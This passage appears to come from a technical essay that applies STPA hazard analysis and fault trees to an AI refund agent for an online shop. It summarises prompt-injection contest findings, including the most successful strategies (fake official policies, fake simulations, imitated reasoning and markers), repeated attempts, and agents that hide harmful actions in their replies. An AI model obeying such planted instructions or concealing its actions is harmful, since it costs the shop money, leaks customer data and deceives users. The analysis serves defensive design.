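But GPT-5.6 Sol, which handled the keys perfectly, had the highest error rate of the three GPT-5.6 models when services ignored a filter, at 89.4%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible but wrong search results about half the time. Even on questions they could answer correctly without searching, they adopted the false result in 33% to 40% of cases. In Kraishan's tests, agents with extended reasoning noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it, although these were mostly older or smaller models than the ones Li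 tested.

Agents can also notice a problem without dealing with it. Dip and colleagues had software warn agents when a count failed the addition check. The open-weight models expressed much less confidence in their answers, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs. That figure fell to 18.2% once the instructions allowed them to answer that the count "cannot be determined". GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong counts fell to 11.3% with the warning alone. It could use evidence of a fault but rarely obtained that evidence unprompted.

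Telling agents to verify tool results has had mixed effects. Agents given this instruction adopted less false content in all three of Yang and colleagues' settings (web search, summaries by another model and calculations), but a similar instruction made no measurable difference in Kraishan's experiment. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, which helped when the tool returned an error message but not when it returned partial data.

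In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agent could recover the correct value by calling the same tool again. Agents that noticed an error succeeded 65.5% of the time if they repeated the call and 38.7% if they didn't. Repeating the call would not help if an order database were an hour behind. The analyst should therefore count the agent's ability to notice errors as a safeguard in the fault tree only if the agent has another source that would reveal the error and tests show that the agent uses it.

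## Tool results and documents written by an attacker

An out-of-date database gives the refund agent wrong information about whichever orders have not been updated. An attacker can choose which order to target and what to write, and can try again after a failure. Attackers can easily reach the agent because `read_ticket` gives it whatever anyone writes to the shop. Some attacks work like a faulty record, so an unsafe information flow (UIF) describes them well. Others give the agent an instruction without telling it anything false.

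### The handbook's security question

Leveson and Thomas think an analyst can include security in STPA with little extra work. After finding feedback that could lead to an unsafe control action (UCA), the analyst considers "only one additional possibility": that an adversary injects, spoofs, tampers with, intercepts or gets to see that feedback. For the refund agent, the answers might be:

| The adversary | Example | Result |
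|---|---|---|
| injects feedback | A forged courier notice enters the order record and reports a lost parcel | UCA-2 |
| spoofs a source | A stranger writes to the shop under a customer's name and asks for the order details | UCA-3 |
| tampers with feedback | Someone changes "delivered" to "lost" in the order record | UCA-2 |
| intercepts feedback | Someone stops news of an earlier refund from reaching the order database | UCA-1 |
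| gets to see feedback | Someone reads order details on their way to the agent | H-2, without a UCA |

Leveson and Thomas ask similar questions about the controller's decision rule, about commands on their way out and about the controlled process.

Their examples of attacks on feedback all concern an aircraft's wheel speed. An adversary fakes a low reading, delays the real one by overloading the network, blocks it, or cuts power to the sensors. The brake controller then gets a wrong speed, a late one or none, as it might after an ordinary fault.

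Attacks of this kind fit easily into a fault tree, because "The record wrongly reads lost" is the same event whether a courier scanned the wrong parcel or somebody forged the entry. The researchers who developed UIFs mention forgery but do not pursue it. In their paper on the four types, Chen and colleagues list malicious spoofing beside noise and faulty wires, and in the related study of the reactor display they mention "fabricated or false data". Bao and colleagues include falsified signals in their definition, but the causes they list are noise, loose wires, bad timing and software defects.

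Forgery can reduce the protection an AND gate gives. Suppose the shop refunds a lost parcel only if the courier's status and the customer's message both indicate that it never arrived. They will rarely both be wrong by accident. But someone who can forge the status can also write the message, so the analyst should enter that person as a common cause of both events.

### A false record and an unauthorised command

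Suppose a parcel has arrived safely, so the shop owes no refund. One attacker forges the delivery record to read "lost". Another leaves the record alone and writes "Refund this order" in a message to the shop.

The forged record is a type D UIF, a wrong value. The agent reasons correctly from it and pays, which is UCA-2. An independent source, such as the courier's tracking page, would show that the record was false.

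"Refund this order" is an instruction and makes no factual claim, so no other source can contradict it. The agent already has the correct record, so if it pays anyway, it has followed the customer's instruction instead of the shop's rules. Leveson and Thomas put this in a separate category, *unsafe control input*, in which a controller gives a bad command because another controller told it to. The nearest of the four UIF types is type B, information that arrives when nobody needs it. Most type B cases in the earlier table of tool faults led to no UCA, so an analyst working from that table could easily dismiss the attack.

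An honest customer might write the same sentence. It is dangerous only if the agent obeys it without checking whether the shop owes the money.

The distinction is less clear when an attacker forges a command from someone with authority. The attacker might add a page to the policy documents telling the agent to refund every order from the spring sale without checking delivery. The agent receives the page through `search_policy`, which the analyst has drawn as a route for commands from staff. The page is a command, and it also falsely implies that staff wrote it.

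Many successful attacks seem to work this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several settings. One group posed as official documents that replaced the agent's usual guidelines. Another group told the agent that it was in a simulation and offered it a fake control panel, and it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Both groups deceive the agent about who is in charge without needing to deceive it about the facts of the task.

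The analyst can make STPA cover such cases by adding "this instruction comes from the shop's staff" to the beliefs the refund agent must hold correctly. A planted policy page then causes a false belief, as other misleading feedback does. This does not cover the case in which the agent knows that a customer wrote the instruction and follows it anyway.

### Why a language model confuses them

A customer's message can ask for a refund, give a different email address, or tell the agent to ignore the order record, so this one route can lead to UCA-1, UCA-2 and UCA-3. The delivery status in an order record is much more limited, since it can only be one of a few words. It is almost as limited as a thermostat's thermometer, which an attacker can't use to give the thermostat a new rule.

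All of these reach the model in the same context as the shop's instructions. Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing physically separates commands from readings.

Attackers exploit this. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attack attempts in their study into 27 strategies. Imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate overall, at 4.3%. Imitating the markers was among the most successful strategies against both GPT and Claude models.

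The shop can't solve the problem by telling the agent to ignore every instruction in a tool result, because `search_policy` exists to return instructions and customers make requests the agent should act on, such as closing a case because the parcel has arrived. The agent has to work out who wrote each instruction and whether that person is allowed to decide the matter, using only the text and its markers.

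### The case that STPA already covers this

An advocate of STPA can reply that the unsafe action is the same whatever the attacker writes. UCA-2 covers any refund for an ineligible order, so a new trick doesn't add a UCA. The shop can turn UCA-2 into a rule that the agent must not refund ineligible orders, and look for ways to enforce it against both errors and attacks.

William Young and Leveson based STPA-Sec, a security version of the method, on this idea. In *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) explain that it focuses on controlling a system's vulnerabilities because a list of threats is always out of date. They compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls, which protects it whoever the enemy is.

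The study by Dziemian and colleagues gives the argument some support. People made about 272,000 attempts, all aimed at the harmful actions in just 41 scenarios. An engineer who could make those actions impossible would not need to know any of the 27 strategies.

The STPA advocate can also cite Leveson and Thomas, who reassure readers that mislabelling an arrow does not change the scenarios identified in the fourth step. The security question in that step explicitly includes injection.

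### The case for separate threat modelling

Security specialists often start with the attacker, using *threat modelling* to ask who might attack, what they want and which parts of the system they can reach. Someone who favours this approach can find gaps in the STPA argument.

The reassurance about labels applies only to a command that is missing or late, so it also failed for the search query that leaked a customer's address. An injected command arrives on time in a message the agent was supposed to read, and every fact in that message may be true.

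The analysis of unsafe control input also misses commands from an attacker. Leveson and Thomas treat this category as already covered because the analyst has by then listed the UCAs of every other controller, but an attacker is not a controller in the diagram. The refund agent's analyst drew the customer to one side, as someone without authority, and so listed no UCAs for the customer. The list of bad commands the agent might receive therefore includes only those from shop staff.

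Thomas's four classes do not fully close this gap. The analyst can put the attack in class 1, where the order record is correct and some other input leads the agent to pay. Under the procedure, the analyst then looks for the source of that input in class 2, using a template for explaining why the agent's information fails to show the true state of the order. In this attack the information does show it, so an analyst who follows the template's wording may never ask who wrote the message.

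Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in STPA-Sec. Yu and colleagues write that Schmittner, Ma and Puschner reported that it gives no guidance on deliberately caused scenarios, leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to control, and does not cover confidentiality. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found that it can miss essential security issues, and recommended combining it with threat models based on data flow. The complaint about deliberate causes applies fully to the refund agent, but the one about confidentiality matters little because the agent's analyst listed the leak of a customer's data as a loss at the start.

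As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose replacing the control structure with a diagram of functions and the data that pass between them, then asking how each function could behave insecurely. Possible causes include the function's inputs, the way other parts call it, its computing resources and its links. They tried both this method and ordinary STPA-Sec on a system that unlocks a car with a smartphone, and concluded that theirs finds more problems to do with information. This evidence is limited because they analysed only one system and had designed the new method themselves.

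A diagram of this kind would at least show the customer's message as an input to the agent's decision. But Yu and colleagues' prompts give "incorrect inputs" as an example of what to look for, and "Refund this order" isn't incorrect. An analyst could therefore overlook the command even with a diagram drawn for security.

Unlike a slow database, an attacker can also look for a way past a check that the shop adds. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker can tailor an attack to a particular defence and may need only one success.

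There is little direct evidence on how often analysts miss commands that arrive through channels they have drawn as feedback. Carlucci and colleagues left out false feedback to their coding agent, while the builders of the hazard-analysis tool considered tampered input, but neither study tested this.

### Asking who can write to the agent

The objections concern STPA's fourth step. The refund agent's analyst can keep the losses, hazards and UCAs, because none of them depends on how an attack works. For each route into the agent, the analyst can also ask who can write there and what would happen if the agent followed their instructions.

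| Route | Who can write there | If the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Anyone who writes to the shop | UCA-1, UCA-2 or UCA-3 |
| `search_policy` | Staff, and anyone else whose text gets into the documents | Any of the four UCAs, for many customers |
| `get_order` | The shop's own software, and the courier or customer if the record includes delivery notes | Any of the four UCAs |
| Receipt from `issue_refund` | The payment company | UCA-1 or UCA-4 |
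| Receipt from `send_email` | The mail company, and the recipient's mail server if it sends back an error message | UCA-3 |

Treating everyone who can write to the agent as a possible controller of it fits STPA's worst-case approach. It also reveals attack routes that look harmless. For example, if an email bounces, the error message may contain text from a server the recipient runs, and the recipient may be the attacker.

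In the fault tree, each route then needs one branch where the text is false *and* the agent believes it, and another where the text gives a command *and* the agent obeys it. A second source of facts makes the first branch less likely but does little to prevent the second, since the agent may obey even when it has the correct facts.

### How often agents obey

The second branch depends on how readily a model obeys text in its tool results. Security researchers call an attack that plants instructions there *indirect prompt injection*. Dziemian and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of it, a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan AI organised with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

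Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the contestant write one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a product review. The contestant tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action related to its task. In one scenario, the contestant had to get an agent that was checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final reply to the user.

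Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other 11 models in between. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, as the refund agent does (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a difficult science test were so weakly related to resistance to attack that the relationship could be due to chance.

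These rates are too low for the shop's purposes because they leave out most attacks that the agent revealed in its reply, and a refund that the agent openly reports still costs the shop money. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it in roughly half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action between 1% and 3% of the time.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another contest where the scoring method mattered. Contestants attacked ten models and five defences, and an attack scored only if the agent also finished the user's original task. The paper's main results count every attack that got the agent to do what the attacker wanted, whether or not it finished the user's task, which is closer to what the shop needs to know.

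### One attempt or many

A rate per attempt also doesn't show what a determined group can achieve with many attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, but contestants still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so contestants were not running out of attacks that worked.

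The refund agent resembles a single scenario that anyone can attack every day. Once somebody finds a message that works, they can use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again.

Tests by AI developers and security companies show how much repetition matters, and how much depends on what the agent is doing:

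| Model and task | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, against very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% in 200 attempts |

The first row comes from a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other two come from Anthropic's own tests without extra safeguards, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026. The same model never failed on one task but failed most of the time on another, so the shop can't infer its own risk from a published figure for the model it uses.

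The contest made attacks easier in some ways. Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and an outsider usually wouldn't know either. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper limit for single-message attacks. The refund agent's customers, however, can read the agent's reply, adjust their next message and try again, which the contest did not test.

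### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Testing an agent against a stored list of attacks is cheaper than paying people to invent new ones, but the results can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on all the models. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model.

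How well the attacks transferred depended heavily on which model they had first worked on. None of the collected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that tested Opus with only those attacks would have concluded that it was immune, although contestants who could adapt their attacks had succeeded against it in 13 scenarios. Attacks that had worked on Opus worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81%. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

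### Newer models

The models in the contest date from 2025, and later ones are harder to fool. In a Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The figures were 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, two other Anthropic models. No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser with Anthropic's own software. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

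OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The refund agent gets nearly all of its information from tools and outside content. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

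With rates this low, most people who paste a known trick into a message to the shop will fail. The remaining risk comes from people who keep trying and from successful messages that others can copy. A rate of zero across 129 scenarios is good evidence about those scenarios, but attackers will choose different ones if they can.

### Planted documents

Attacking the agent through `search_policy` takes more steps than writing it a message. In *retrieval poisoning*, the attacker plants a document where the agent's search can find it. Harm requires three events, joined by an AND gate: the document gets into the collection, the search returns it, and the agent relies on it.

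The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues covers only part of the third event. They put the attacker's text where the agent was certain to read it, so their rates don't measure how often a search would have returned it. Their attacks were also commands, but a planted document may contain a false rule instead.

Yang and colleagues' experiment with altered search results is closer to that case. Models repeated plausible false answers about two-thirds of the time, and an attacker can choose to write plausible ones. The rate could be lower for the refund agent, because the search may also return the shop's real rule and the agent could notice the conflict.

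The first two events depend on how the shop manages its documents. If only staff can edit the collection, an outsider has to get into a staff account or persuade an employee to add the page. If the search also covers product reviews or a customer forum, anyone can post text there, and an attacker can repeat the words customers use to make the search more likely to pick the planted text.

Once the page is there, it can do more damage than a message, which usually affects only one case. A planted refund rule can affect every customer whose question brings it up, until somebody finds and removes the page.

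## Estimating how often bad observations lead to unsafe actions

A fault tree shows which faults are enough to make the refund agent pay twice, but not whether the shop should expect one double refund a year or twenty a month. The analyst has to give each basic event a probability to estimate that frequency. Nuclear engineers have tried to do this for software that has almost no record of failures, and their results show how much such an estimate depends on its assumptions.

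### A failure rate without failure data

Analysts usually take a hardware failure rate from records of similar parts. New control software for a nuclear plant has few such records, so Bao and colleagues estimate its failure probability from the quality of its development. In their method, BAHAMAS, they assume that software failures result from human errors during development. They also assume that analysts can predict how often a program will fail by comparing its development with that of existing programs of similar design and purpose.

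The analyst lists the errors that could lead to a particular unsafe control action (UCA) and joins them in a Bayesian network, a diagram for calculating how likely an outcome is from the probabilities of its causes. The network gives the probability that the finished software contains an undetected fault. The analyst then multiplies:

failure probability = φ × probability of an undetected fault

Here φ is the failure probability of comparable existing software, divided by the probability that such software contains a fault. If comparable programs fail once in 10,000 uses and have a 20% chance of containing a fault (both figures are invented), φ is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. A new program with a 30% chance of containing a fault would then fail with probability 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.00015 per use.

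Bao and colleagues applied the method to a processor that sends trip signals in a reactor's digital shutdown system. For one of the processor's UCAs, they got 1.871 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 5,300. The method isn't precise enough to justify four digits. The method's developers say it gives a rough estimate, and they assigned the same figure to a second kind of processor because they lacked the details to tell the two apart.

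The shop can't easily copy this method because it would need a known failure rate for comparable refund agents, and a language model's mistakes often can't be traced to a particular programmer's error. But the shop can run its agent on thousands of test cases and count the mistakes, which is much harder to do with a reactor.

### How much of the figure is shared

The shutdown system has eight of these processors, two in each of its four divisions. The figure of 1 in 5,300 includes cases where one processor fails alone and cases where several fail together. To separate them, Bao and colleagues use a modified *beta-factor model*. A beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the modified version, a component can belong to several groups, each with its own beta. If Q is the component's total failure probability, then:

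chance that a whole group fails together = (beta of that group) × Q

chance that the component fails alone = (1 − the sum of its betas) × Q

Each processor belongs to two groups, one of all eight processors, which run the same software, and one of the pair in its division. To calculate a group's beta, the analyst uses a scorecard to grade eight defences against shared failures, such as diversity, separation and testing, from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade has a point value, and the beta is the total divided by 100,000. The group of all eight processors got a beta of 0.429, of which 0.24 came from the worst grade for redundancy and diversity.

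Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, had earlier divided the same total very differently:

| Failure | Zhang and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One processor alone | 83% | 0.3% |
| Both processors in a division | 12% | 57% |
| All eight processors | 5% | 43% |

The estimated chance that all eight fail together rose more than ninefold, although the total stayed the same. The earlier shares almost match the later paper's betas for hardware, so the change probably comes from a new scorecard for software. The hardware scorecard can't give a beta above 0.3. Bao and colleagues extended the range to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity. They call this a preliminary solution.

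The split hardly matters for this reactor. Both papers put the chance that the shutdown system fails at about 1.3 in a million, and more than 95% of that comes from control rods failing to drop. The split would matter far more in a system whose only safeguard was the eight processors.

### Assuming that the software fails

An analyst can avoid estimating a failure probability by setting it to 1. In guidance from May 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts this method for judging how much a common cause failure matters. A plant's engineers calculate the risk as if the failure were certain and compare it with the risk if the failure never happened. The NRC treats the failure as insignificant if it raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million and the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million. The engineers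 may use a probability below 1, but they have to justify it.

The NRC takes a similar approach to faults that mislead people. A fault in a control room's alarm panels may leave the safety systems working but stop the operators from doing what they should. Engineers can assume the operators will fail, or calculate a lower probability if they can justify it, for example because other instruments would show the operators what was happening. Chen and colleagues assumed failure in their study of the reactor display.

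Bao and colleagues object to a similar procedure that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, published in 2021. They argue that assuming failure can hide the benefit of new equipment. In their model, the failure probability is about 4.3 in a million for the old analog shutdown system and about 1.3 in a million for the digital one. An analyst who sets the digital system's failure probability to 1 can't see that improvement. The plant may also pay for different backup equipment to deal with software faults that barely affect its overall risk.

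### Double refunds in 10,000 cases

The shop can make the same choice between estimating and assuming the worst for UCA-1, in which the agent refunds an order the shop has already refunded. All the shop's figures below are invented.

- **i = 0.0005** is the chance that the agent pays a second refund through an error of its own, such as misreading a correct record.
- **q = 0.002** is the chance that the shop has already refunded the order but the record is stale and doesn't show it.
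- **c = 0.9** is the chance that the agent pays when it gets such a record.

The shop avoids a double refund only if the agent makes no such error *and* no stale record leads it to pay. The chance of a double refund is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − i)(1 − qc) = 1 − 0.9995 × 0.9982 ≈ 0.0023

That is about 23 double refunds in 10,000 cases, 5 from the agent's own errors and 18 from stale records. If the analyst assumes a stale record always leads to a payment, c is 1 and the total rises to about 25.

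The cautious assumption that c is 1 makes little difference here because the agent nearly always acts on a stale record. If c were 0.1, there would be only 7 double refunds in 10,000 cases, 5 of them from the agent's own errors. An analyst who assumed that c was 1 would still estimate 25 double refunds and might advise the shop to spend its money on the order database, although the agent's own errors caused most of them.

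The shop could measure q by comparing the order database with its payment and store-credit records at the time of each request. To measure c, it could give the agent stale records in tests. If the agent paid in 18 of 20 tests, the estimate would be 0.9, but with so few tests the true value could plausibly be from 0.68 to 0.99. Across that range, the total would only vary from about 19 to 25 in 10,000.

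Measuring i takes much longer because the agent rarely makes such errors. Even 6,000 test cases without one would show only that i is probably below 0.0005 (with 95% confidence). The shop would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

A rate per case also doesn't show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once. Delays in the order database cause a few bad refunds each week, whereas errors in the policy page might cause none for a year and then hundreds in a week. The long-run average could be the same for both.

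### What a second record is worth

Suppose the agent must also check the payment system, and pays only if neither record shows an earlier refund. A stale record now causes a double refund only if the other record is stale too. If the two go stale independently, each with probability 0.002, the chance that both do is:

q² = 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004

Now suppose that a tenth of the stale cases have a cause that affects both records (b = 0.1). Staff might have refunded the order in store credit, for example, which neither record shows. The chance that both are stale becomes:

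bq + ((1 − b)q)² = 0.0002 + 0.0018² ≈ 0.000203

This is about 50 times higher than for independent records. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so the result would still be 0.0002 even if the shop eliminated every separate fault.

The shop could estimate b by looking at past cases in which the order database was stale and counting how often the payment system also failed to show the refund. If the two failures were independent, this would happen in about 2 of every 1,000 such cases. If b were 0.1, it would happen in about 100 of every 1,000.

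The second record is still worth having because it cuts double refunds from 23 to about 7 in 10,000 cases. Treating the records as independent makes one branch of the tree 50 times too small but lowers the estimated total only to 5, because most of the remaining double refunds come from the agent's own errors. The analyst should therefore look at the whole tree before spending much time on b.

With documents, b can be as high as 1. For example, if two searches return copies of the same page, the formula gives q, the same as for one search.

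Two agents built on the same model fall in between. A second agent that reviews each refund may catch an occasional mistake by the first, but both may misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. The pair would score poorly for diversity on the nuclear scorecard, but its betas were not designed for language models. The shop would do better to count how often both agents get the same test case wrong.

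### When somebody chooses the case

The figure for q applies to customers who don't know that the order database is slow to update. A customer who does know could phone the shop, get a refund by hand, and write to the agent within the hour. For that customer, q is 1 and the chance of a second refund is about 90%. Checking a second record that is also delayed would not help, because the customer could write before either record showed the first refund.

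An attacker who wants the agent to obey an instruction can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. So a defence that stops 99% of malicious messages will probably fail at least once against an attacker who sends 100.

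The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Attackers can learn from the agent's replies, which makes later attempts more likely to work. But some targets resist almost every attack, so an attacker who has failed 50 times has probably picked a difficult one. In the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63% (the match with the earlier 63% is a coincidence). The lower figure is only partly reassuring for the shop, because an attacker who fails with one kind of request can try another.

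The number of attempts also depends on how much a false refund is worth, how easy it is to send another message, and whether somebody has posted a working message online, all of which are outside the agent. The shop can calculate what 100 attempts would achieve, but it can't tell from its past records how many attempts to expect next month.

### Probabilities or worst cases

There is reason to distrust such estimates even when no attacker is involved. Leveson argued in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) that it is impossible to predict likelihood with any accuracy. Past data describe systems that differ from the new one, and people change how they use a system over time.

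Leveson also rejects the idea behind methods like BAHAMAS, that careful development is evidence of safety. According to Leveson, almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and careful programming doesn't correct a wrong requirement. Bao and colleagues examine requirements documents, but these won't include a requirement that nobody thought of, as with the false leg signal on the Mars Polar Lander.

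Leveson's main example is the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, which rated a loss of communication as relatively unlikely. Leveson points out that such a loss contributed to a 1994 friendly-fire accident involving Black Hawks. An STPA of the upgraded helicopter also found realistic ways this and other supposedly improbable losses could happen. Leveson calls the evidence anecdotal. It shows that particular estimates were poor, but it doesn't show that nobody can make a good one.

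Leveson proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The strongest controls eliminate a cause through design, and the weakest rely on training and procedures alone. For the refund agent, a payment system that blocks refunds larger than the customer's payment would rank far above an instruction to check the record carefully. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) likewise defines risk by how well the controls enforce safety limits. An analyst using this approach doesn't have to guess s or n.

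But two causes with equally weak controls get the same rank even if one occurs every day and the other once in ten years. Standard STPA has no ranking at all. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, found this to be a problem when applying STPA to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. STPA identified all 40 component failures and all four operator errors in the plant's existing analysis, and described the operator errors in more detail. But it did not show which scenarios mattered most, and the owner of a finished plant probably can't fix them all. Koivisto concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time in this case, though the system was simple.

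The two sides agree more than their general statements suggest. Leveson accepts that engineers can calculate how much redundancy helps against hardware failures, and Bao and colleagues use STPA to find the events whose probabilities they then estimate. The two sides still disagree about which other events have a rate stable enough to measure.

Stale order records probably do, as long as staff and customers keep behaving as they have. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month and the average refund is 40 euros, 23 double refunds cost it 920 euros a month. Checking a second record would prevent about 16 of them and save about 640 euros a month, which the shop can compare with the cost of the work. A worst-case analysis would list both causes of double refunds, but the shop could not use it to decide whether the work was worth paying for.

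Attacks and unnoticed mistakes in the refund rules don't have stable rates, so the analyst can assume that they happen, as the NRC allows, and work out the damage. If a successful message can get an attacker only one 40-euro refund, and the shop can stop anyone from repeating it, the shop may decide to accept the loss. If the message can get the attacker another customer's order details (H-2), the shop needs a safeguard that still works after the agent has been fooled, because reducing s from 1% to 0.1% would only mean that the attacker needed about ten times as many messages.

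## Turning the findings into constraints on the agent

A safeguard has to be outside the language model to keep working after an attacker has fooled the agent. The same safeguard can also stop some mistakes that no attacker caused. To design one, the analyst turns each unsafe control action (UCA) into a constraint and decides which part of the system outside the model will enforce it.

### Inverting the four UCAs

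*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) explains that in STPA the analyst inverts each hazard into a condition that prevents it, and that every such constraint needs at least one controller. The analyst can invert UCAs in the same way. For example, "the agent issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the order" becomes "the agent must not issue a refund when the shop has already refunded the order".

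The shop can put that sentence in the agent's instructions, but the agent may misread it, or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. Software between the model and the payment system can refuse a request that violates the constraint, if a program can check the constraint.

| | Constraint on the agent | A version that software can check |
|---|---|---|
| C-1 | It must not issue a refund when the shop has already refunded the order | All refunds on the order, including store credit, add up to no more than the customer paid |
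| C-2 | It must not issue a refund when the order is not eligible | The order record meets the conditions in a table of refund rules that staff maintain |
| C-3 | It must not send order details to an address that is not the customer's | The recipient's address is the one on file for every order in the email |
| C-4 | It must issue a refund when the shop owes one | Within three days, every request ends in a refund, a refusal with a reason, or a transfer to staff |

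The constraints describe the world, but software can check them only against records. It can check whether the courier marked a parcel as lost, but not whether the parcel is actually lost. Writing down both the constraint and its check lets the analyst see what can still go wrong. For example, the check for C-1 works only if somebody records every store credit.

The check for C-2 replaces the model's reading of the policy with a table. This works for a rule like "within 14 days of delivery", but a rule about "reasonable wear" needs judgement, so cases under it have to go to staff.

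C-4 conflicts with the other three constraints, because an agent that never paid or emailed anyone would satisfy C-1, C-2 and C-3. The shop therefore has to decide what happens after each blocked request. Even then, the check for C-4 only enforces a deadline, so a wrong refusal passes if it is made on time.

### Choosing a remedy

Thomas suggests looking for solutions by adding or removing feedback, control actions, controllers or processes, or by changing what one of them must do. The solution can be in a different part of the system from the fault. For example, a late order record is a fault in the feedback, but a limit in the payment system can stop the double refund it would cause.

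| Remedy | Example for the refund agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add or replace feedback | `get_order` returns the email address on file | Someone has taken over the customer's account and changed the address |
| Check freshness | The software rejects an order record that the agent read more than five minutes ago | The agent read the record just now, but the database is an hour behind |
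| Check origin | `search_policy` returns only pages that staff have published | Staff published a page with a typing error |
| Require independent sources to agree | The order database and the payment system must both show no earlier refund | Staff gave store credit, which neither source shows |
| Remove a tool | The software sends standard emails, and the agent loses `send_email` | The agent can still pay refunds that the shop does not owe |
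| Limit an action | The payment system refunds no more than the customer paid, and only to the original card | The agent refunds an ineligible order for the first time |
| Ask a person | Staff approve refunds above 200 euros | Staff rely on the same wrong record, or approve out of habit |

Removing tools can prevent most attacks with little effect on an agent's ordinary work. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for a GPT-4o agent on 76 of the benchmark's tasks. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time without a defence, and 6.5% when a model used the task description to choose the relevant tools before the agent started. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as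 it did without a defence. A classifier that looked for planted instructions lowered the attack success rate almost as much, to 7.9%, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence.

The shop can't copy this filter directly, because its customers write the task description. An attacker only has to mention a refund to get `issue_refund` included. The shop could instead offer customers a menu and run "Where is my parcel?" cases without that tool. Attackers would then choose the refund option, so refunds would still need a limit.

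Limits can block honest customers too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway outside the model that allowed payments only to known payees. On 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, no attack succeeded, and the gateway blocked seven payment attempts or other calls that served the attacker. It also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. The models resisted these attacks even without the gateway, so its only measured effect on one of them was harmful. The shop would make an equivalent mistake if it refused a refund because the customer's original card had expired, which would lead to UCA-4 unless staff took over.

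### A leak with no attacker

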